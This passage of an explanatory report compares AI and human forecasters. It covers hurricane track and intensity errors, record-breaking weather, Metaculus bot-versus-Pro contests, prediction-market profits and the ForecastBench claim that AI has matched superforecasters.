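| 72 hours | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| 96 hours | 17.2 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| 120 hours | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

In the Atlantic, neither side was clearly better. The model was ahead by less than a knot from 36 to 60 hours, and the forecasters were ahead at 12 hours and at five days. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters did better at every lead time.

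The Atlantic results also show why forecasters report skill as well as error. Intensity was hard to predict that season because three of the five hurricanes reached Category 5, the highest on the scale, and many storms strengthened very quickly. At 72 hours, the Center's average intensity error for all its forecasts was 15.8 knots, 45% above its five-year average. The error of the simple statistical baseline rose even more, from 19.2 knots to 31.6, so the Center's skill against that baseline rose from 43% to 50%.

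Rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots within 24 hours, is the hardest case to forecast. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025. For storms that intensified rapidly from 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts detected a larger share of the episodes than the models did, and also did better on a measure that penalizes false alarms. This is weak evidence about how DeepMind's model compares, because only one season of its forecasts was available.

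Earlier learned models predicted a storm's path well but not its intensity. Kate Musgrave, a researcher at Colorado State University who evaluates these models, explains in KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) that large-scale features of the atmosphere determine the path, and AI models capture those features well. She attributes the success of Google's model to additional training data on how past hurricanes developed.

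ECMWF's learned model did well on storm tracks in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than simple climatology, according to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms. So far it applies only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble. A learned model can therefore be good at one part of a forecast and useless at another, so users can't judge its intensity forecasts from its accuracy on tracks.

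### Experts with the model on their screens

The forecasters used the DeepMind model in making their own forecasts. As Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, the model made them unusually confident that the storm would strengthen rapidly, and they cited it in their forecast (Freedman, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, 2025). By then the Center was "routinely deferring" to the model, Norcross wrote in his review of the season for Fox Weather (*Bryan Norcross*, 2025). In 2026 the Center also added the model to some of its consensus aids, its operations chief, Dan Brown, told the news agency AFP (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

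The errors in the official forecasts are probably smaller than they would have been without the model. The model's lead on tracks is more impressive because the forecasters could have copied its predictions. On average, their departures from the model made the Atlantic track forecasts in the comparison worse at every lead time up to four days, as Meehl would have expected from his broken-leg argument. The intensity results are harder to interpret because some of the forecasters' accuracy may have come from the model.

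Forecasters had good reasons not to copy the model in 2025. Nobody knew at the start of the season that it would turn out to be the best, and some of the new AI systems were not reliably on time with their output. It is also hard to tell when a learned model will be wrong. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), Lowry describes the models as a "black box" and says that forecasters don't know why the models get a forecast right or wrong. A forecaster who knows that a physics model handles a certain wind pattern badly can discount it when that pattern appears. With a learned model, forecasters have to discover such weaknesses by watching its errors over many storms.

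The Center also tries to keep its forecasts steady, which average error does not measure. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth from one run to the next, and officials who have ordered an evacuation can't easily reverse it six hours later. Forecasters therefore move their track gradually until they are sure that a shift is real. Lowry writes that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to do this. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the lowest track errors but at first jumped around much more than the official forecast. Part of the gap in accuracy may therefore come from the Center's preference for steadiness, but it is unknown how much. A smoothed version of the model's track might be both steadier and more accurate than the official one.

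### The 2026 season

The Center published its scores for 2025 in March 2026, and the figures so far for 2026 are preliminary. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compiled results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. According to Lowry, DeepMind's model again beat the official track forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. The model did only about as well as the Center on intensity, where HCCA, the weighted average of models, did best.

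Lowry reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) that DeepMind's model was still ahead on track forecasts in mid-October, after Hurricane Isaias had struck Florida. The physics ensembles of NOAA and ECMWF had predicted landfall too far west, towards Louisiana and Mississippi, and at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the actual location, Destin. The AI ensembles of ECMWF and NOAA also predicted the track much better than the physics ensembles. The analysis came from HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded in June 2026 after leading the introduction of AI models at the Center.

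Forecasters still did better than the model on Isaias's intensity. Their official forecasts were 20% to 40% more accurate, according to a statement by the Center's director, Michael Brennan, reported in Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026). Brennan also said the model had done badly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific.

Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, in a season with just 10 named storms, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026). The Pacific had its most active season on record, so most of the new evidence on hurricanes will come from there. In a broader test of more than 200 tropical cyclones around the world, published in *Nature* in August 2026, DeepMind researchers and forecasters from the Center found that the model's three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier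 models' two-day forecasts. The developers were testing their own model, but the Center's 2025 figures for tracks are consistent with the result.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Several studies have found that physics models predict extreme weather better than learned models do. This is unsurprising, because a learned model has few examples of extremes to train on and, by definition, none of weather beyond the records in its training data, while the equations of physics still apply on a record day. A global study of record-breaking temperatures and winds by Zhang and colleagues, which Wessel and colleagues describe as the most systematic, found that learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild, especially for heat.

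Wessel and colleagues reply that the studies mostly compared two different kinds of forecast. Suppose the record at some place is 38°C, and in a certain situation there is a 70% chance that the temperature three days later will be 34°C and a 30% chance that it will be 40°C. A model trained to minimize squared error will learn to predict the average, 35.8°C, so it will never predict a record in that situation, even if it has learned the chances perfectly. A single run of a physics model gives one possible outcome, so it will sometimes show 40°C.

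Judging forecasts only on days when the record was broken favours any forecast biased towards heat, because it hides false alarms. The physics run seems better on those days because it predicted some of the records and the learned model predicted none, but it also predicts records that don't occur. If its result is a random draw from the two possibilities, its average squared error over all such situations is 15.1, twice the learned model's 7.6.

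An ensemble can give the probability of a record directly. In the example, a good ensemble would give 30%, for an expected Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). The learned model's single forecast, read as "no record", would score 0.30, and each physics run, read as a yes or no, would score 0.42.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles with ensembles. They tested GenCast and a newer DeepMind model, WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics ensemble for temperatures over land in 2022. They also included a version of the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services usually correct raw output before publishing it. A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded the highest value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and time of day.

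| Record heat in 2022 | Brier skill against the raw physics ensemble, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| Corrected physics ensemble | 14% | 9–16% |
| Raw physics ensemble | 0% | 39–45% |

The ranges in the last column cover the different lead times. The raw physics ensemble missed many records completely because its forecasts were too close together. Three days ahead, records happened 48% more often than it predicted. The statistical correction fixed the misses, but records then happened 28% less often than predicted. For WeatherNext 2, the difference was about 3%.

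These results answer the criticism for heat, as long as people use the ensembles. A single forecast from a model trained on squared error will still predict too few records, as Zhang and colleagues found. The new study also covers only one year, and some of the values it counts as records may already have been exceeded between 2018 and 2021. It did not test wind, and earlier case studies found that AI models had trouble predicting the maximum wind speed of mid-latitude storms.

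## How do AI forecasters fare in live contests with people?

Weather models train on decades of weather measurements, but questions such as whether a particular company will go public by March usually have no such record, so forecasters have to read and weigh the news. AI forecasters now do this with language models. In contests run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of its best human forecasters clearly beat a team of the best AI systems in three of the four seasons up to mid-2025. In both 2026 contests, the human team's lead was too small to show which team was better.

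### From question to probability

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes an AI forecaster as an ordinary language model inside a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a long research process. Many scaffolds follow roughly the same steps. One question in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest was whether OpenAI would file its first registration statement for a stock-market listing before 15 March.

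The program first has the model split this into smaller questions. Has the company hired banks? How long do companies usually take to file after they start preparing? Would a confidential filing count under the question's rules? The model writes search queries for each question, and the program sends them to a news service or search engine. The model then discards irrelevant, outdated or unreliable results and summarizes the rest.

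AI forecasters can research a question more thoroughly than most people would have the patience to. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board and, for another question, monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. But AI forecasters still can't open some web pages that people can, and they are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

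The model then turns the research into a probability. Metaculus runs its own simple AI forecasters, or bots, with a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt includes instructions to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. It also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The bot does this five times and submits a combined forecast. If the five runs gave 4%, 6%, 7%, 10% and 35%, the median would be 7%, so a single run that had misread a rumour would have little effect on the forecast.

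Five runs of one model can all make the same mistake, so some bot builders combine models from different companies, much as NOAA combines learned and physics-based weather models. The maker of nostreambot, the highest-ranked open-source bot of spring 2026, included Grok because its forecasts correlated only weakly with those of the other models.

It is hard to tell which of these steps matter most. Metaculus asked bot makers about their methods and compared the answers with the scores of 42 bots. Bots that researched subquestions or extracted text directly from web pages tended to score somewhat higher, and bots that combined several forecasts tended to score slightly lower. But Metaculus tested 33 features, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Four features looked significant, but none remained so after a correction for the number of tests.

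A more controlled test came from eight pairs of Metaculus's own bots. Both bots in a pair used the same prompt and the same model, but one had a setting that made the model reason for longer. That bot scored higher in all eight pairs. If the setting made no difference, this would happen about once in 256 times, although the pairs were not fully independent because they answered the same questions. The program built around the model also seems to matter more than it used to. Metaculus's best simple bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

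### Why past questions give flattering scores

The quickest way to test an AI forecaster is a backtest, which uses questions whose outcomes are already known. Developers get thousands of results in a day instead of waiting months. They can also change the instructions and rerun the same questions, because the system keeps no memory of its last attempt. Hindustan Times points out that no human forecaster can start over this way. Backtests are useful for improving a system, but they are weak evidence that it can beat people, because information about the outcomes can reach the system before it makes its forecasts.

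One problem is that the model may recall the outcome from its training data. Telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this, since nobody can check that it has done so. Developers can limit the test to questions that were settled after the training data ends, but this leaves few questions for the newest models.

Search is the other main way answers leak into a test. Developers can restrict a search to pages dated before the forecast, but a page dated 1 March may contain an update from 20 March. A search engine may also rank an obscure article highly because of what happened later. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a test made in 2026 uses only questions that have been settled, and one asks whether a minister will resign before 2030. The answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be settled until 2030.

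Recent training can help a model even if it has never seen the outcome. FutureSearch, another company that builds AI forecasters, checked Claude Opus 5's backtest results for leakage. Most of the wins FutureSearch reviewed were correct "no" answers to questions with a deadline, and a sample of the model's search queries contained no terms that became relevant only later. But the model's training ended closer to the test dates than that of some rivals, so FutureSearch could not rule out that the model searched better because it knew more about the news of spring 2026.

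The outcome of a live question doesn't exist yet, so a model can't find it in its training data or through a search. But live tests are slow and small, and a model could copy forecasts that people have already posted.

### A contest with hidden forecasts

Metaculus designed its contests between people and bots to prevent such copying. The spring 2026 contest ran from 7 January to 15 April, with questions on politics, economics, technology, sport and other subjects. Bots answered 297 scored questions. Ten Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their record on the platform, answered 99 of these, drawn at random within some scheduling constraints.

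The Pros had three days for each question and the bots had the last 90 minutes of that time. Neither side could see the other's forecasts. Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood when the question closed, so a bot gained nothing by updating more often. But a bot did have an advantage over any Pro who settled on a forecast on the first day and missed later news. The Pros had the advantage of seeing and discussing each other's forecasts.

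Metaculus formed a bot team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer. If it had chosen the ten best on the questions both groups answered, the team would have included bots that were merely lucky on them. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score for a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

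where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually happened. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. If the bots give an event 60%, the Pros give it 70% and it happens, the score is −15. If it doesn't happen, the bots gave the correct outcome 40% and the Pros gave it 30%, so the score is +29.

Like the Brier score, this score rewards honest probabilities, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus' guide to its scores, gives the example of raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9%. In head-to-head points, the change gains about 0.9 if the forecaster is right and loses about 230 if she is wrong. In a contest of 99 questions, one such error would lower the average by about 2.3 points.

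### From a clear defeat to parity

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, the bots typically gave it about 41%. With a score of −1.25, the bots would typically give it about 49.4%.

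The bots showed no improvement over the first four seasons, and the intervals are so wide that the true gap could have been about 15 points throughout. The change between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be luck in the choice of questions, since the two intervals are far from overlapping. The widths of the intervals imply that the standard deviation of the score on a single question fell from about 42 points to about 18, so the teams also disagreed less. The bots may have come closer to the Pros' judgment, or the 2026 questions may have been easier, which would bring any two good teams' forecasts closer together.

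In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Wilson reports that the Pros' lead in the following season was 0.26 points (p = 0.935). The interval in the table is a rough calculation from that p-value. The summer lead is closer to zero than the spring lead, but its interval is wider, so the estimate is less precise.

Both results show parity in the sense that the bots' and humans' scores were too close to tell apart. With the variation seen in spring, it would take about 800 questions for the interval around a 1.25-point gap to exclude zero. A non-inferiority test checks whether the bots trailed by less than a chosen margin, but Metaculus had not set one. With a margin of 5 points, equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 47.6% instead of 50%, the bots would barely have passed in spring and would have failed in summer.

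The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions. If each team were equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. But a team can win most of the questions and still be less accurate overall. Suppose the Pros give each of ten events a 95% chance, the bots give each one 85%, and nine happen. The Pros win nine questions by 11 points each and lose the tenth by 110, so the bots come out ahead by about one point per question. In spring, too, many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the Pros' wins.

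### Teams, individuals and types of question

The bots did less well individually. Metaculus ranked the people and bots together by the sum of their peer scores on the 99 questions. A forecaster's peer score on a question is 100 times the difference between their log score (the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome) and the average log score of everyone else. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and the tenth finished below two bots.

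Part of that gap comes from missed questions, which add nothing to the sum. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, skipped five questions, and its average of 20.5 was almost the same as the ninth Pro's 20.6. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2, higher than six of the Pros, but came 15th because it answered only 71 questions, which also left more room for luck in its average. The Pros' individual scores overstate their individual skill, since each Pro could learn from the other nine. By summer, Wilson found only four Pros ahead of every bot.

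Combining bots into teams improved their scores, but only up to a point. Against the Pro team in spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.1.

The spring results also differed by type of question. The bot team scored −2.5 on the 63 yes-or-no questions and −5.0 on the nine multiple-choice questions, but +3.5 on questions that asked for a number, such as the average price of petrol in April. A year earlier, the bots had lost on all three types by 15 to 33 points. The numeric result rests on 27 questions at most, and some of the advantage may come from how forecasters enter their answers. A bot sends a probability distribution as data, while a person has to draw one by clicking on a screen. Some bot makers had used this to put sharp spikes of probability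 on whole numbers, until Metaculus changed the format of those questions. The system also rejects the very worst numeric forecasts, so bots are not penalized for them.

All of these questions were short-term: the spring ones had outcomes by May 2026, at most about five months after they opened. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes Metaculus's contests for this. Good Judgment sells forecasts by people, so it has an interest in the answer, but the limitation is real. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told the press he thinks human judgment still has an advantage over periods of years. Nobody has been able to test this properly, because good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

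### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to the public, in which people and AI systems compete on the same leaderboard. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

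Unlike the contest with the Pros, the Cup rewards forecasters for being close to the right answer for as long as possible. Under Metaculus's general rule for tournaments, a forecaster's rank depends on the sum of her peer scores, each averaged over the time the question is open. She gets zero for any question she skips and for any time before her first forecast on a question.

Suppose a tournament has 50 questions. A person who averages 20 points on the 30 questions she has time for gets 600. A machine that averages 15 but answers all 50 gets 750 and wins, although it was less accurate on the questions it answered. But the average score on a question is zero, the same as for skipping it, so answering more questions adds to the total only if the forecaster is better than the field.

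Frequent updating can matter as much. On a question open for 100 days, news on day 40 might raise the true chance of the event from 30% to 80%. A forecaster who updates 20 days late will score about 20 points lower than one who updates at once if the event happens, and about 25 points higher if it doesn't. At an 80% chance, the delay lowers the score by about 11 points on average. For comparison, the combined forecast of all Metaculus users has an average peer score of 14.8, which is enough for a place in the site's top ten.

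A program can check the news on every question every day, while most human entrants have jobs that limit their time. Metaculus averages scores over time to encourage updates, since it aims to give readers accurate forecasts in real time. A program's frequent updates therefore help readers who want a current probability. But its placing in the Cup can't show whether it drew better forecasts from the same evidence or only checked the evidence more often.

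The human competition is also weaker than in the contest with the Pros. Anyone can enter the Cup, but the world's best forecasters might not. Metaculus usually hides the crowd's combined forecast at first, but entrants can see it later, so an AI system may do well partly by following people. Luck also matters when hundreds of entrants compete on one set of questions. Preseen came third in the spring Cup but did not make the top five in summer. Liang's win was probably not all luck, since his system was also leading a separate contest for AI systems at the time.

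*Telling the Future* compares such placings to exhibition matches, although its author works for one of the competitors and could have presented them as more significant. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* goes much further and cites the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance". The Cup can't support a claim about top humans. The contests with the Pros are better evidence that AI forecasters equal them, at least for teams of bots over a few months, but neither of the 2026 Pro contests supports the claim that AI forecasters beat them. The Forecasting Research Institute also claims likely parity on a separate test, ForecastBench.

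### Profits on prediction markets

Some developers point to the money their systems have made. One of the developers behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history, according to Hindustan Times. Alexander heard similar figures from a founder at a conference in June 2026. Another founder said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander acknowledged that the results could be luck, but he believed the founders.

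Such figures are subject to survivorship bias, which makes a method look better than it is because only its successes are reported. A developer whose system lost all of his $35 has no reason to mention it at a conference, and journalists have no reason to write about him.

Traders who start with $35, have no advantage and bet at fair prices will still hold $35 on average, so at most about one in 55,000 of them can end with $1.94 million. Fees would make such a run even rarer. Luck alone could produce up to 18 such fortunes, on average, among a million traders, but the chance of even one among 500 AI developers would be below 1%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation if the developer belongs to a small group, and a much better one if he is one of the most successful of all Kalshi's customers.

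Even a profit that isn't luck may not mean that the AI predicts better than a Pro who has the same information. A trader can make money by reacting to news a few minutes before everyone else, or by finding markets where the other traders are careless. The developer, rather than the AI, may also have chosen the bets or their sizes.

A portfolio is better evidence of forecasting skill if its owner announces it in advance and reports the result, good or bad. FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi began with $100,000, and in September 2026 it was up 6% since June. A gain of that size over three months could easily be luck.

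## Has AI matched superforecasters on ForecastBench?

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced that several AI systems had probably matched them on its test, ForecastBench. The best systems' scores are too close to the superforecasters' to tell which is better. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the new AI systems answered entirely different questions. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

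### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses only questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, to prevent leakage. FRI releases a new set every two weeks, and AI developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts. Each set now has 250 "dataset" questions and 250 "market" questions, all with yes-or-no answers.

A program writes the dataset questions by filling in templates with public data on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. One question from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30 days of the preceding year. Forecasters give up to eight probabilities for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

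Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, platforms where people trade or post forecasts. One question asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Forecasters give a single probability, and they can see the platform's probability as it stood about ten days before the deadline for submitting forecasts. FRI treats this figure as a market price, although Metaculus has no trading and its figure is a combined forecast.

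People have taken part in ForecastBench only once, in July 2024, when Karger and colleagues had 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answer 200 questions between them. Each superforecaster first answered 20 questions alone. About halfway through the nine-day period, they could start to see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. At least three superforecasters answered each question, with an average of about eight, and the median of their forecasts counted as the group's forecast.

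The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096 (lower is better), and the public's was 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when given market prices and 0.136 without them. For market questions that were still open, the researchers scored each forecast against the platform's latest one instead of the outcome, which favours anyone who agrees with the crowd.

### The claim of parity

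The models then improved steadily. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. By January 2026 the gap was 0.017, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds). Extending the trend, they projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from January 2026 to November 2027. FRI's announcement came four months before the projected date.

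An earlier paper, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), reported that its system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such results, does not consider them conclusive. One result it lists, a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111 for the superforecasters, comes from two rounds whose outcomes were already known, so leakage may have helped the AI. FRI bases its own claim on forecasts that the systems made before the outcomes occurred.

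FRI tested whether each system's score was compatible with accuracy equal to the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these values shows that a system is equal to the superforecasters, and the lower ones are stronger evidence of a difference. FRI did not set how small a difference would count as equal.

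FRI cautions that the comparison with 2024 relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and that the scores may shift as more outcomes become known. The confidence intervals of many systems overlap substantially, so FRI considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. FRI considers this result especially important because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions depend mostly on looking up figures and calculating how often something happens.

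On dataset questions alone, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. FRI expects most of these early rankings to hold, but some have not. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that four DeepMind models were above the superforecasters there in March 2026, but only one still was in mid-April.

### What the market score measures

The market questions make up half of a forecaster's overall score. To compare people and systems that answered different questions, FRI uses the market's own error as the measure of difficulty:

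adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score.

The market's score uses the price on the day the forecasts are due. On the 57 market questions from July 2024 that now have outcomes, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003. The superforecasters' adjusted score is therefore −0.0173, where a negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. This is a skill of 17% with the market as the baseline.

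FRI publishes the result on another scale, the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

On the index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50% scores 50. The score is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't leans the right way every time but scores only 51.

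Before converting an adjusted score, FRI adds back the market's average Brier score over all the questions in the pool, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. For the superforecasters, this gives

100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6.

These figures come from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). It is an unreviewed forum post, but Dominus has published the code, so others can check the calculations. Dominus also calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the price shown to participants. That price is about ten days old by the deadline, and its Brier score was 0.0076 worse than the newer price's. Copying it would therefore give an index of 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)), or 70.9.

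| Market questions, August 2026 | Adjusted score | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copying the price shown | 0.0076 | 70.9 |

Dominus treats 70.9 as the score a forecaster would get by adding nothing to the information supplied. But a system with internet access can look up the latest price just before it submits, which would bring its score close to 72.3. Cassi's system and the superforecasters score above both numbers.

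Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted score runs from −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi and from −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters. Cassi's first place is therefore weak evidence that it forecasts better than they do.

Index scores from different dates are not comparable either. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed, because the average market error that FRI adds back rose by 37% as newer questions entered the pool. In April, Good Judgment used the index to calculate that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. If the same two adjusted scores are combined with the August average, the difference is about 33%.

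### Which entries beat the market?

Dominus compared 527 entries, including the superforecasters, with the market. He found that 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better, after correcting for the number of tests to limit the expected share of false findings to 5%.

Even without the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) clearly beat the market. Luck could explain two such results, because about 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and about two of them would appear to beat it even if none had a real advantage.

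Dominus argues that the correction is too strict for these two, because other people had singled them out before he ran his tests. The argument is good in the case of the superforecasters, whom FRI chose as its human standard before it had any scores. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which FRI named because it topped the table. Some of the results that put it there were probably also used in the August test.

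The 442 losing entries include many older models and many that FRI ran with simple instructions and no web search, so that count is weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. With only 57 questions, the superforecasters would need a very large lead over the market to remain significant after a correction for 527 tests, so the absence of a significant winner doesn't prove that nobody can beat the market.

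### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied to FRI's announcement eight days later. It sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but readers can check most of its objections against the data.

Its main objection is that FRI compares AI systems that keep improving with people who made their forecasts in July 2024. FRI accepts this, and the difficulty adjustment only partly solves the problem. For market questions, the adjustment assumes that the market was about as hard to beat in both periods. That could be wrong if the mix of near-certain and uncertain questions changed, but when Dominus corrected for this, the superforecasters' score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Markets may also have become more or less accurate since 2024, which his test can't detect.

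Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI has to link the two periods through the models that took part in them. Suppose the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.03 better than an old model's on the 2024 questions, and a new system's is 0.04 better than the same old model's on the 2026 questions. The method would put the new system 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters. But the old model may have done worse in 2026 only because its knowledge was out of date, which would make the new system look better than it is. FRI therefore leaves a model out of the difficulty estimates once its training data is more than a year old. As a result, the link between 2024 and 2026 runs through several models in turn, and each step adds uncertainty.

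Only new human forecasts can settle whether AI has matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's contests between Pros and bots, which Metaculus said the Pros had won every time "by a large margin". Wilson has since reported that the Pros' lead was only 0.26 points for summer 2026.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating. Its April post claimed that they did not work in teams at all, but the second half of the exercise included a group stage. A typical Good Judgment project does have at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the ForecastBench average. Doubling the number of forecasters would probably not help much by itself. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 16 forecasts instead of eight lowers the error variance by only about 6%. Longer discussion might help more, since Good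 Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams did better than individuals.

ForecastBench takes one forecast per date from both people and machines, so neither side can gain by revising it after the deadline. The machines may still have had the same small advantage as Metaculus's bots, because they received the questions only a day before the deadline and could use later news.

The choice of questions is a stronger objection. Dataset questions suit machines, and developers can now tune their systems to the templates and data sources, which are known. Good Judgment adds that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. According to Dominus's figures, about half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little for a forecaster to add. These points limit the claim to questions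 of this type, but they don't make the scores wrong. Good Judgment says that language models have not matched its superforecasters on its clients' questions, but it calls the sample small and gives no scores.

In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent to an FRI survey argues that with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. This concern applies to any claim based on the top entry, and luck could explain Cassi's narrow lead on market questions. The median superforecaster in the same survey, published in February 2026, expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028.

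### Do the systems copy the market price?

Good Judgment's last objection is that AI systems may be copying the market, and some clearly did. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly.

Ordinary models forecast much better when they are given the price. FRI runs its own models on the same questions with and without it. According to Dominus, the models typically had an index of 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price, they reached 68.1, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher.

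Copying the market can't fully explain Cassi's score, since even a copy of the latest price would get about 72.3. But the market does influence Cassi's forecasts. In the version its developers described in January, the system compares its own forecast with the market price, and if the two differ widely, a language model reviews the forecast and can change it. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, about twice the gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters in August, although the January improvement was in the overall score and not the market score alone.

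The superforecasters also saw the market price, and one wrote that its 36% seemed "about right", so it is fair for an AI system to use the price too. Where the forecast came from matters a great deal to someone who already has the price and wants to know whether an AI system can improve on it, though not to a reader who only wants the most accurate probability.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems itself, measures how much forecasts improve predictions based on the market price. The researchers fitted one statistical model that predicted outcomes from the price alone and another that also used the forecasts. Language models' forecasts improved the prediction by about 0.001 nats (the unit of the natural-logarithm score) per question, compared with about 0.09 for those of the 2024 superforecasters.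 If the price gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, a gain of 0.09 would raise this to about 55%, and a gain of 0.001 would raise it to 50.05%.

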